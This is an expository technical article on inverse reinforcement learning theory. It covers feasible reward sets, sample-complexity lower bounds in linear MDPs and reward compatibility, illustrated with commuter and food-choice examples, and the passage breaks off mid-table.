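# Inferring sets of compatible rewards from demonstrations in large state spaces

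## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and the set of rewards that fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts from demonstrations by an agent, called the expert, and looks for the reward function behind them. This is useful because people generally find it easier to demonstrate a task than to write down their goals as numbers. An engineer who has the reward can also use it to train a machine in surroundings where the expert never worked.

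Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for it. They also encountered its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. Since 2021, one line of theory has tried to estimate this whole set. The approach works well when an algorithm can go through the environment's states one by one, but badly when there are too many of them.

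### Markov decision processes

The theory models the expert's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). A finite-horizon MDP has S states, A actions and a horizon H, the number of decisions in one episode. A distribution d_0 gives the probability of each starting state, and a transition model p gives the probability p_h(s'|s,a) that action a in state s at stage h leads to state s'. Here, the reward r_h(s,a) is always between −1 and 1.

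Suppose a commuter makes two decisions each morning, so H = 2. The first is whether to take the main road or the side road. The main road leads to clear traffic with probability 0.8 and to a jam with probability 0.2, while the side road leads to each with probability 0.5. At the second stage, the commuter is in one of these two traffic states and drives on to work. For simplicity, the reward at this stage depends only on the traffic, not on the action. Choosing the main road gives a reward of 0, and choosing the side road gives 0.1 because it has a view. Clear traffic then gives 1 and a jam gives 0.

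A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each stage. Its expected return J^π(r) is the average total reward per episode under that policy. "Always take the main road" has an expected return of 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and "always take the side road" has one of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The optimal return J*(r), the highest expected return of any policy, is therefore 0.8.

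The Q-function Q^π_h(s,a) is the expected reward from stage h onwards for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. At the fork, it equals 0.8 for the main road and 0.6 for the side road. The occupancy measure d^π_h(s,a) is the probability that an agent following π is in state s and takes action a at stage h. For the main-road policy, it is 1 for taking the main road at the fork, then 0.8 for clear traffic and 0.2 for the jam. Multiplying the occupancy measure by the reward and summing over states, actions and stages gives the return J. For a fixed policy, the return is therefore linear in the reward, and the occupancy measure is enough to compute it under any reward.

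### Why more data does not settle the reward

Now hide the reward. An observer knows the transition probabilities and watches the commuter take the main road every morning for as many years as you like. Assume, as most of this theory does, that the commuter behaves optimally. The observer may then conclude that the main road is at least as good as the side road, which comes to

r(main) − r(side) + 0.3 × (r(clear) − r(jam)) ≥ 0,

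where 0.3 is the amount by which the main road raises the chance of clear traffic. This is one inequality in four unknowns. Another thousand mornings would only confirm the commuter's policy, which the observer already knows, and would not add a second inequality. Here are four rewards that satisfy it. The last column supposes that the council widens the side road, which then leads to clear traffic with probability 0.95.

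| Candidate | Main road | Side road | Clear | Jam | Lead of main road today | Lead after widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants clear traffic, enjoys the view | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| Likes the main road for itself | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Likes the main road, and jams too | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.15 |
| Indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The indifferent commuter's all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. The first two rows matter more in practice. Both rewards explain this morning's behaviour, but they imply different behaviour once the side road is wider. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) deal with this by assuming that every reward that explains the expert in the original environment also explains the expert in the new one. They think this assumption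 is unavoidable for an observer who has seen behaviour in only one environment. The assumption fails for the commuter who wants clear traffic.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, sort the responses to the ambiguity into three groups. The oldest is to add a rule that picks one reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. With rewards bounded by 1 in absolute value, the basic form of this rule gives the commuter +1 for the main road, −1 for the side road, +1 for clear traffic and −1 for the jam. These extreme values come from the rule and the bounds, and the commuter's behaviour is no evidence for preferences that strong.

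Other researchers ask for more information, for instance demonstrations of the same goals in an environment with different dynamics. This can help a great deal. If the observer also sees the commuter switch to the widened side road, a second inequality joins the first:

r(main) − r(side) ≤ 0.15 × (r(clear) − r(jam)).

Together, the two imply that the commuter likes clear traffic at least as much as jams, which rules out the third row. The second row is ruled out too. (The all-zero reward still fits, as it always does.) *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which demonstrations from two experts, with the same reward but sufficiently different transition laws, yield a reward that transfers to any transition law. Such demonstrations cost money, so the environments should be chosen carefully. In *Inferring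 Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then select the ones that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The number of demonstrations in their guarantee grows at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available. Often, though, the observer has only one environment.

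### The feasible set

The remaining response is to stop asking for a single reward. The feasible set contains every reward under which the expert's policy π^E is optimal:

R = { r : J^{π^E}(r) = J*(r) }.

For the commuter it consists of all the rewards that satisfy the first inequality above.

Metelli and colleagues (2021) argued for estimating the whole feasible set because this separates estimation error from the choice of a reward. They describe an IRL algorithm as a choice function that takes a problem and returns one member of the feasible set. The error in that one reward depends partly on the data and partly on how the algorithm chooses. The feasible set depends only on the environment and the expert, so one can study how errors in estimating those two carry over into the set and leave the choice of a reward for later. Anyone who wants to plan must still make that choice.

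The set itself is older than the proposal to estimate it. Ng and Russell had already characterised it through conditions on the Q-function: every action that the expert takes must have the same value, and no other action may have a higher one. The 2021 paper added an explicit recipe for producing its members. In the finite-horizon version, which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, a reward is feasible exactly when one can write it as

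r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − Σ_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s') − A_h(s,a) × 1{π^E_h(a|s) = 0}

for some function V, with V_{H+1} = 0, and some function A that is never negative. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the expert never takes action a in state s at stage h, and 0 otherwise.

The construction of a feasible reward starts with a freely chosen value V for each state at each stage. The first two terms then give the reward that makes all actions in a state equally good, and the last step subtracts a penalty A from the actions that the expert avoids. For the commuter, V could be 1 for clear traffic, 0 for the jam and 0.8 for the fork. The main road then gets 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The side road gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 before the penalty, and a penalty of 0.2 lowers this to 0.1, as in the original story. Other values and penalties produce other members of the set, subject only to the bounds on the reward.

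The formula depends on which actions the expert's policy might take in each state, including states the expert never enters, but not on the exact probabilities of those actions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) point out in *Reward Compatibility* that earlier definitions were stricter than the one above because they covered these unvisited states. The condition J^{π^E}(r) = J*(r) concerns only returns from the start of an episode. If the side road led to a ferry, the older definitions would require the commuter's hypothetical behaviour on the ferry to be optimal, but this condition would not.

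### Learning the set from samples

In practice the observer doesn't know p or π^E, so an algorithm has to estimate both from samples and output an estimated set R̂. Metelli and colleagues (2023) judge how good R̂ is by its Hausdorff distance from R. This distance is at most ε if every reward in R is within ε of some reward in R̂, and every reward in R̂ is within ε of some reward in R. Without the second condition, an algorithm could pass by outputting every possible reward.

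Samples are random, so no algorithm can promise a good estimate every time. The usual promise has two parameters, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ:

P( distance(R, R̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

An algorithm that meets this condition on every problem in the class is probably approximately correct, or PAC. Its sample complexity is the number of samples it uses to do so. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the distance between two rewards is measured. The 2023 paper uses the largest difference between them at any state, action and stage. It proves that if the sets are close in this sense, then for each reward in R, planning with some reward in R̂ gives policies that lose at most an amount of order Hε. The result does not identify which reward in R̂ to use, and the paper lists the link between guarantees on the set and guarantees on one selected reward as an open question.

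The number of samples an algorithm needs also depends on how it may collect them. A generative model takes any state, action and stage and returns a random next state. A generative model of the expert takes any state and stage and returns an action that the expert might take there. With a forward model, the learner begins at a starting state, follows some policy and sees only what happens along the way. Someone studying the commuter's town could query a generative model directly about driving in a jam, but with a forward model they would have to get into a jam first, which takes five mornings on average by the main road and two by the side road.

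Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that a generative model removes most of the difficulty of exploration, because querying all state-action pairs equally often is the most efficient way to find an optimal policy in the tabular case. With a forward model, however, some states may be almost unreachable, and no reasonable number of episodes will determine the reward there. Guarantees then have to use a weaker distance that weights the error at each state by how often a policy could reach that state.

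In IRL, the learner starts out ignorant of both the expert and the environment, and the two kinds of ignorance may need different remedies. In the online setting, which Lazzati and colleagues (2024) describe as common, the demonstrations are a fixed dataset from the past, while the learner explores the environment through a forward model. Sample complexity is then a pair of numbers, τ^E for the expert and τ for the environment, and one may be small while the other is prohibitively large.

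Tabular algorithms, which treat each state separately, need a number of samples that grows up to quadratically with the number of states. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that agree, up to logarithmic factors, on the order (H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S), even with a generative model. A helicopter's position, orientation and speeds make up twelve numbers, so a grid with only ten levels per number has 10^12 states, and the state space for driving is no smaller. These algorithms are therefore impractical for the robots and vehicles that make IRL attractive.

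One factor of S in that bound comes from having to sample at each state, and the other from having to learn, for each state and action, a whole distribution over S possible next states accurately enough for the worst reward in the set.

### Linear MDPs

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same trouble with large state spaces. It addresses this with function approximation, which describes rewards, values or dynamics using a limited number of parameters shared by many states. The learner can then use what happens in one state to learn about similar states, so it does not need to visit them all.

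The version that theorists usually try first is the linear MDP. It assumes a feature map φ that turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers. The learner knows φ. For each stage h there are a vector θ_h of d numbers and d signed measures μ_h = (μ_h^1, …, μ_h^d) over the states, all unknown to the learner, such that for every state s and action a

p_h(·|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(·)⟩ and r_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩.

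The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. A signed measure is like a probability distribution except that it may take negative values and need not sum to one. The definition also bounds the scale by requiring ‖φ(s,a)‖₂ ≤ 1, ‖θ_h‖₂ ≤ √d and ‖|μ_h|(S)‖₂ ≤ √d, where |μ_h|(S) is the vector of the d measures' total masses over the state space, counting negative mass as positive.

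The commuter's fork fits with d = 2. Let φ be (0.8, 0.2) for the main road and (0.5, 0.5) for the side road, and let the first measure put all its mass on clear traffic and the second on the jam. If the town has ten thousand forks, and each road at each fork leads to some mixture of these two distributions, the learner has only two distributions to estimate, while a tabular learner would have twenty thousand.

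Those two distributions may still be complicated objects, each spread over a vast number of states, and learning them outright could be hopeless. The trick is that nobody has to. Put the definition into the formula for the Q-function and the result, for any policy π, is

Q^π_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h + Σ_{s'} μ_h(s') V^π_{h+1}(s')⟩,

where V^π_{h+1}(s') is the expected reward that π collects from s' onwards. The right-hand entry in the brackets is a vector of d numbers, however many states there are. A learner can estimate it by linear regression, as *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) explains for a related setting, without ever recovering μ_h. Jin and colleagues turned this into an exploration algorithm whose regret, the total reward it forgoes while learning, is of order √(d³H³T) after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Neither S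 nor A appears in the bound.

Linear MDPs are appealing as a first test case because they allow provable guarantees that don't depend on the number of states S. They also include the tabular case, since any finite MDP is linear when each state-action pair has its own coordinate, which makes d = S × A. If a new problem can't be solved even with this much structure, it is unlikely to be solvable with less.

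The assumption is strong, and Lazzati and colleagues call it "simple but strong" in their 2025 paper. Two roads with the same feature vector must lead to the same distribution over next states and carry the same reward. In the ten-thousand-fork town, a commuter cannot prefer one of two equally congested roads for its view unless the view is a feature. A worse problem is that roads with clear traffic must lead to the same distribution over next places from every fork. This is unrealistic because the place a driver reaches next depends on where the driver is now.

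Lee and Oh (2024) prove in *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework* that d must be at least S/U, where U is the largest number of states directly reachable from any one state. If we pick transition distributions one at a time, each reaching some state that none of the earlier ones reach, then no combination of the earlier distributions can reproduce a later one, so d must be at least the number we pick. Each distribution covers at most U states, so if every state is reachable from somewhere, we can pick at least S/U of them. A warehouse robot with a million possible positions and five reachable at each step would need at least 200,000 features, so a bound that depends on d instead of S helps little in that case.

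The available features may not be the right ones. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether an MDP is linear in a given feature map, and the test rejects linearity in every case reported. These results count only against the feature maps tested, since every finite MDP is linear in some feature map, even if it is only the useless one with a coordinate for every state-action pair. Approximate linearity can also be enough. Jin and colleagues show that when the true transitions lie within ζ of linear ones, their algorithm incurs extra regret of order ζdHT, which is tolerable for small ζ but keeps growing with T.

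In IRL, the linear assumption restricts the transitions and the reward, but the expert's policy can still differ arbitrarily from one state to the next. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set therefore takes at least S queries to the expert in the worst case, and better features do not remove this requirement.

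## Why the feasible set cannot be learned when states are many

Without features, the expert's choice in one state doesn't restrict the rewards in other states, so the values and penalties in Metelli and colleagues' 2021 recipe never conflict. In a linear MDP they can conflict, because the same d reward weights θ_h apply in every state. The expert's action in one state therefore restricts the rewards in all the others, and one unseen expert action can change the whole feasible set.

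### One weight vector for every state

In their 2024 paper, Lazzati and colleagues describe the feasible set of a linear MDP exactly. At each stage the optimal Q-function equals ⟨φ(s,a), w_h⟩ for some vector w_h. A linear reward is feasible when its w_h satisfies

⟨φ(s,a^E) − φ(s,a), w_h⟩ ≥ 0

for every state s that the expert visits at stage h, every action a^E that the expert takes there and every other action a. The weights of the reward itself then follow by subtracting what the agent can expect to collect later:

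θ_h = w_h − Σ_{s'} μ_h(s') max_{a'} ⟨φ(s',a'), w_{h+1}⟩, with w_{H+1} = 0.

Each visited state adds inequalities on the same d reward weights, and these inequalities may conflict. Suppose a driver meets one of two forks each morning and makes a single decision. The only feature is the probability of clear traffic, so the reward for a road is θ times that probability, with θ between −1 and 1. At the first fork, the main road has probability 0.8 and the side road 0.5. At the second, the main road has 0.6 and the side road 0.9. If the driver takes the main road at the first fork and the side road at the second, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If the driver takes the main road at both, θ must satisfy 0.3θ ≥ 0 and −0.3θ ≥ 0, which leaves only θ = 0. The driver may prefer main roads, but "main road" is not a feature, so the only linear reward that explains the behaviour is zero for every road.

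Lazzati and colleagues state a general condition for this collapse. At each stage, the features of the actions the expert takes form one pool, and the features of the actions the expert rejects in the same states form another. The researchers conclude that the feasible set contains only the zero reward if no hyperplane separates the two pools at any stage. For the driver who always takes the main road, the pools are {0.8, 0.6} and {0.5, 0.9}. No threshold separates them, so the set collapses.

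As printed, however, the proposition is false. A slight variant of the example, not given in the paper, refutes it. Suppose the second fork offers 0.4 on the main road and 0.1 on the side road. The pools are now {0.8, 0.4} and {0.5, 0.1}, and again no threshold separates them, because 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Yet the main road is better at both forks for every positive θ. The mistake is to compare actions across states, when the expert only chooses among the actions of one state. The right test uses the differences φ(s,a^E) − φ(s,a). If w_h = 0 is the only vector that satisfies all the inequalities at every stage, then every θ_h is also zero and the set has collapsed. The impossibility proof doesn't rely on the faulty proposition.

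### The impossibility proof

The proof uses a setting that favors the learner. The expert is deterministic, so one query in a state reveals the expert's action there, and the learner may query any state. The problem has only one stage, so the learner has no transitions to estimate. It has two actions, a1 and a2, and S states, each with a positive probability of being the starting state. The single feature is 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 in every state, so the reward is θ for a1 and 0 for a2.

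Consider S + 1 possible experts. Expert 0 always plays a1. For each j from 1 to S, expert j plays a1 in every state except s_j, where it plays a2.

Expert 0 is optimal whenever a1 is at least as good as a2, so its feasible set is all θ in [0, 1]. For expert j, the states with a1 require θ ≥ 0 and s_j requires θ ≤ 0, so its feasible set is {0}, whichever state s_j is.

Suppose the learner faces expert 0 and makes fewer than S queries. Every answer is a1, and at least one state s_j stays unqueried. Expert j would have given the same answers, so the learner must return the same estimate R̂ in both cases. But the two experts' feasible sets are some distance c > 0 apart. If the required accuracy ε is below c/2, no single R̂ can be within ε of both sets, by the triangle inequality, so the learner fails against one of the two experts.

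The argument holds for any metric between sets. If distance is measured by the largest difference between two rewards, c is 1, since θ = 1 belongs to one set and the nearest member of the other is 0. Weighting each state by how often a policy can reach it doesn't help, because the full difference appears in every state under the policy that always plays a1.

In the 2025 version of the theorem, Lazzati and colleagues say that the learner needs "at least" S queries. The 2024 version's wording, "of order S", is safer. The proof above is exact for a learner whose queries follow a fixed rule, but a learner that picks states at random can use slightly fewer queries if it may fail with probability δ. With S = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, for example, it can query 950 random states, return {0} if it ever sees a2, and return [0, 1] otherwise. It is always right about expert 0 and right about each expert j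 with probability 0.95.

The saving is small, though. If the learner runs with the same random choices against expert 0 and expert j, its two outputs can differ only if it queries s_j. They must differ with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or the learner would fail too often against one of the experts. So it must query each of the S states with at least that probability, and make at least (1 − 2δ)S queries on average. With δ = 0.05, a helicopter problem with 10^12 grid states would still require at least 9 × 10^11 queries on average, which is far too many to be practical.

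Learning from a fixed dataset is even harder, because the learner can't choose which states to observe. If each demonstration starts in a random state, the chance of missing a particular one of the S states after n demonstrations is about e^(−n/S). Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3S demonstrations.

### Weaker assumptions about the environment

Linear mixture MDPs may have enough structure even if linear MDPs do not. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) studies these environments, in which each transition distribution is a mixture of known basis distributions and the learner has to find only the mixing weights. The features describe a state, an action and a next state together, and they place no restriction on the reward.

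Each state has its own rewards, so the feasible set can't collapse as it did above. Lazzati and colleagues show that the learner still needs order S queries, because it doesn't know which action should have the higher reward in a state where nobody has seen the expert act. With one stage and two actions, as before, the rewards 1 for a1 and −1 for a2 are feasible if the expert plays a1, but if the expert plays a2, the nearest feasible rewards are 0 and 0, an error of 1.

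The sketch looks at the error in a single state. The requirement of order S still holds under a distance that weights states by how often a policy reaches them, although with a million equally likely states this distance would shrink the error in one state to one millionth. Suppose a learner has seen only half of the states, all equally likely. Two experts may agree in every state it has seen and disagree in every other state, which puts their feasible sets at least 1/2 apart even under the weighted distance. The learner cannot tell the two experts apart, so its error is at least 1/4 for one of them.

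Theorists also work with much broader classes of environment. In *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) looked for the weakest assumptions under which the number of samples ordinary reinforcement learning needs does not depend on the number of states. Two earlier candidates were low Bellman rank and low Eluder dimension. Bellman rank is the number of independent patterns in the errors that candidate Q-functions make when checked against the next step. Eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of points in which, at every point, two candidate functions can disagree noticeably despite nearly agreeing on all the earlier points. The paper combines the two into one measure, and the problems with a low value of this measure include both earlier classes.

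All these classes contain the linear MDPs, so a worst case among linear MDPs also applies to them. Methods that work well in these environments when the reward is given therefore don't carry over to learning the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL needs stronger assumptions than ordinary reinforcement learning as long as its goal is to learn the feasible set.

### What changes if the learner knows the policy

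There is one clean exception. Suppose the learner already knows what the expert does in every state at every stage, and which states the expert visits. Only the environment is then unknown, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that about

H⁵d(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

exploration episodes suffice, up to logarithmic factors. The number of states has gone.

The algorithm first explores without any reward (reward-free exploration), so that a near-optimal policy can later be computed for any reward. It then fits the transitions by least squares on the features and returns every reward under which the known policy is optimal in the fitted environment.

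The reason this works is that each reward in the true set has a close partner in the estimated one. Take a feasible reward r and its optimal Q-function. In the fitted environment with transitions p̂, the reward

r̂_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} (p_h(s'|s,a) − p̂_h(s'|s,a)) V*_{h+1}(s')

has exactly the same optimal Q-function, where V* is the value under optimal behaviour. The same actions are best, so the expert is still optimal and r̂ belongs to the estimated set. The two rewards differ only by the error in predicting an average of V*, which linear regression can make small. The same matching works in the other direction. It breaks down as soon as the learner has the wrong expert action in a single state, because r̂ may then fall outside the estimated set.

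The algorithm explores with a routine from *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The routine sorts feature directions by how easily a policy can reach them and collects less data in those that are hard to reach, since errors there rarely affect a return. Its guarantee has a second term of order d^(9/2)H⁶log⁴(1/δ)/ε, which appears in the proof by Lazzati and colleagues but not in their theorem. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the term in the theorem is larger than this one only when ε is below 1/(d^(5/2)H), which is about 0.0003 for d = H = 10. With an older exploration routine, the same proof gives a bound of H⁶d³log(1/δ)/ε², which is smaller at typical accuracies such as ε = 0.1. Neither bound depends on the number of states, S.

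So the missing structure concerns the expert's policy, and learning the dynamics better cannot supply it. Knowing the policy also requires more than being able to query it. Someone with a copy of the expert's control program can run it in any state and see what it does, but the learner in the impossibility proof already had that access through the generative model. To know the policy, they would still have to run the program in about S states or analyse the program itself.

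Copying the expert takes far fewer samples than finding all the rewards compatible with its behavior. The algorithm in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) needs on the order of d/((1 − γ)²ε²) expert samples, up to logarithmic factors, when the Q-functions of all policies are linear in known features. Here γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. The guarantee holds however complicated the expert's policy is. An imitator that errs in one of S equally likely states loses almost no reward, but a learner of the feasible set that makes the same error may get the whole set wrong.

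### Experts who are allowed to be imperfect

People rarely behave optimally, so in 2025 Lazzati and colleagues extended the theorem to experts who fall short of the best return by an amount between L and U. The feasible set then contains every reward under which the shortfall lies in that range. For an optimal expert, L and U are both 0.

The proof uses the same S + 1 experts, with all starting states equally likely. When L = 0, expert 0 loses nothing if θ is positive and |θ| if it is negative, so its set runs from −U to 1. Expert j makes its one unusual choice with probability 1/S, so it loses θ/S if θ is positive and |θ|(S − 1)/S if it is negative. Its set runs from the larger of −US/(S − 1) and −1 to the smaller of SU and 1. The two sets always differ, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

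But how different are they? Once S is above 1/U, both sets end at 1, and their lower ends are only U/(S − 1) apart. With U = 0.1 and a million states, the gap is one ten-millionth. A learner that wants an accuracy of 0.01 can return either set for either expert, so the proof forces S queries only on someone who asks for an absurd accuracy. (For L > 0, the printed set of expert j also contains θ = 1 when S is above 1/L. It shouldn't, because the expert's shortfall at θ = 1 is 1/S, which is less than L. Without that point the gap is again about U/(S − 1).)

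In linear MDPs, the dependence on S disappears when L = 0 and U is positive. The paper doesn't give the following argument for this. Multiplying a reward by a number t between 0 and 1 also multiplies the expert's shortfall by t. Suppose the learner can estimate the shortfall under every linear reward to within κ, where κ is less than U, and returns all rewards with an estimated shortfall of at most U. Any reward in the true set has a shortfall of at most U. Multiplying that reward by 1 − κ/U reduces its shortfall to at most U − κ, so its estimated shortfall is at most U and it is in the estimated set. Similarly, multiplying any reward in the estimated set by U/(U + κ) brings it into the true set. Rewards are at most 1 in size, so neither scaling moves a reward by more than κ/U, and the distance between the sets is at most κ/U.

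The learner can get these estimates without visiting every state, and the number of samples needed does not grow with S. The expert's return under a linear reward depends only on the expert's average feature vector at each stage. These vectors contain H × d numbers in total, which the learner can estimate by averaging over demonstrations. The learner can estimate the best achievable return through reward-free exploration.

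The impossibility result therefore depends on requiring the expert to be exactly optimal. At U = 0 the bound κ/U gives no guarantee, which is consistent with that result, but for any fixed positive tolerance U the set of linear rewards becomes learnable. Learning it gets harder as U shrinks, because κ has to be about εU. The learnability argument also fails if the shortfall has a positive lower limit L, since shrinking a reward may push the shortfall below L.

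### Ties and margins

The only reward that explains expert j in the impossibility proof is zero, which makes all actions equally good. One could fairly argue that such an expert has no goal to infer and that the theory should exclude it.

Suppose the true reward makes the expert's action strictly better than the alternatives in every state. By a lemma in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the expert's policy is then the only optimal one. In the one-feature example, the expert must therefore play a1 everywhere or a2 everywhere, and we can determine which with a single query. More generally, the expert must choose greedily according to some linear Q-function, so its policy has some structure.

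Neither paper by Lazzati and colleagues addresses whether that structure is enough. The two constructions that follow are unpublished checks on their argument.

With three features, the answer is no. Place the S states evenly around a circle at angles t_1, …, t_S, and let

φ(s_i, a1) = (cos t_i, sin t_i, 1)/√2 and φ(s_i, a2) = (0, 0, 0).

With weights proportional to (−cos t_j, −sin t_j, c), the reward for a1 in state s_i is proportional to c − cos(t_i − t_j). If c lies between cos(2π/S) and 1, this reward is negative in s_j and positive in every other state, so the expert that deviates only in s_j is strictly optimal. For the expert that always plays a1, a reward of 1 for a1 everywhere is feasible. Every feasible reward for the deviating expert gives a1 at most 0 in s_j. The two experts' feasible sets are therefore at least 1 apart under the largest-difference measure, and the learner again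 needs order S queries to rule out a deviation.

The margin, the amount by which the expert's action beats the alternative in the state where the two are closest, does shrink in this example. With rewards between −1 and 1, it is at most about 5/S², or five millionths for a thousand states. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) describes the same fragility: when an expert is greedy under a linear Q-function, a small change in the weights may produce a completely different policy. It therefore assumes a kind of noisy expert whose log-probabilities are linear in the features.

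Suppose the margin is at least some fixed β. Then the number of queries needed no longer depends on S. If two states have nearly identical features for each action, the expert must prefer the same action in both, so one query per small region of feature space is enough. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of features, and sometimes the learner has to make that many queries. In 24 dimensions, for example, we can choose 196,560 unit vectors x_i such that the inner product of any two is at most 1/2. (This is the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one.) Give each vector a state, with φ(s_i, a1) = (x_i, 1)/√2 and φ(s_i, a2) = 0. Weights proportional to (−x_j, 3/4) make a2 better in s_j and a1 better everywhere else, with a margin of about 1/7. The learner can therefore need nearly 200,000 queries even with only 25 features and a generous margin.

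A fixed margin therefore helps when there are few features, but it may not when there are many. It does not help in linear mixture MDPs, where the reward can be chosen freely in each state and the expert can strongly prefer either action anywhere.

Earlier work in IRL theory used margins for a different purpose. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes that some reward makes the expert's action better by at least β in every state, and uses this to recover one reward from a known expert policy and estimated transitions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) extends the assumption to continuous states, and β had a large effect on the number of samples in its experiments. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a lower bound of order n log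 n, even with a known policy and a finite number of states n. None of these results concerns learning the whole feasible set when the policy is unknown.

The imitation learning literature comes closer to what would be needed. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) assumes that a linear classifier in known features picks the expert's action and that the classifier's margin satisfies a condition, neither of which follows from the MDP being linear.

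### Smoothness assumptions

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Lazzati and colleagues try two further assumptions themselves, both about smoothness. The first is that the features of any fixed action change slowly from one state to a nearby one:

‖φ(s,a) − φ(s',a)‖₂ ≤ L‖s − s'‖,

where L is now a smoothness constant. This sounds promising, because Q-values in neighbouring states must then be similar. But in the impossibility proof the features of each action are the same in every state, so the assumption already holds there and the proof goes through unchanged.

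Their other assumption is about the expert. The features of the action that the expert actually takes must change slowly:

‖φ(s,π^E(s)) − φ(s',π^E(s'))‖₂ ≤ L‖s − s'‖.

This does let the learner apply what it learns in one state to nearby states. Let Δ be slightly less than the smallest non-zero distance between the features of two actions in the same state. If the learner has seen the expert act in s', and s is within Δ/(2L) of s', then the features of the expert's action in s lie within Δ/2 of features the learner already knows. Two actions with different features can't both be that close, so the learner can work out which one the expert takes. It needs one query for each ball of radius Δ/(2L) required to cover the state space.

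That number may still be enormous. Suppose we rescale the helicopter's twelve coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. If Δ is about 1 and L is 10, covering the space takes about 10^12 balls, as many as there were states in the grid.

Lazzati and colleagues add that Δ may shrink to zero in a continuous space. This seems unavoidable if the features vary continuously and the expert ever switches between two actions with different features. Under the assumption, the two actions must have the same features at the point of the switch, so near that point their features are different but arbitrarily close. Lazzati and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the assumption because it merely lets the learner reconstruct the expert's policy. They call the feasible set an "unstable" concept and conclude that learning it exactly requires knowing the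 exact policy almost everywhere.

### A set that no program can list

The feasible set also has a problem that more data would not fix. Even in the one-feature example, it contains every number between 0 and 1. Lazzati and colleagues point out that no practical algorithm can output such a continuum of rewards, and in 2025 they called the feasible set "a mere theoretical tool" for this reason. Their algorithm for a known policy is efficient in the number of episodes, but nobody can run it as written because it has the same problem.

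An infinite set can have a short description, such as "all θ from 0 to 1". But the description of the feasible set generally consists of the inequalities at the beginning of this discussion, one for each visited state and each rejected action, and a continuous state space has infinitely many of them. A program that can't list the rewards or write down all their constraints can still check how well one candidate reward at a time fits the demonstrations.

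## Reward compatibility: a graded measure of fit

A program that checks candidate rewards one at a time needs a measure of fit. In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues proposed using the expert's shortfall from the best achievable return under the candidate:

C(r) = J*(r) − J^{π^E}(r).

This score is called (non)compatibility because a higher score means a worse fit. It is the reward per episode that the expert would give up if r were the true goal. The score is zero exactly when the expert's policy is optimal under r, so the feasible set consists of the rewards that score zero. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, no score exceeds 2H.

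For the commuter who uses the main road every morning, the score is zero if the inequality for the main road holds, and otherwise it is the amount by which the inequality fails. If clear traffic is worth 1 and the view from the side road is worth 0.35, the side road returns 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85 and the main road returns 0.8, so the score is 0.05. If the view is worth 0.9, the score is 0.6. The feasible set excludes both rewards, although the main road is nearly the best choice under the first and a poor choice under the second.

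### Muffin, cake or soup

Lazzati and colleagues (2025) illustrate the score with an expert who makes a single choice between a muffin, a cake and a soup, and always eats the muffin. Here are three candidate rewards, with names added for convenience.

| Candidate | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Best choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake by a whisker | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | Cake | 0.01 |
| Only cake | 0 | 1 | 0 | Cake | 1 |
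| Soup by a whisker | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | Soup | 0.01 |

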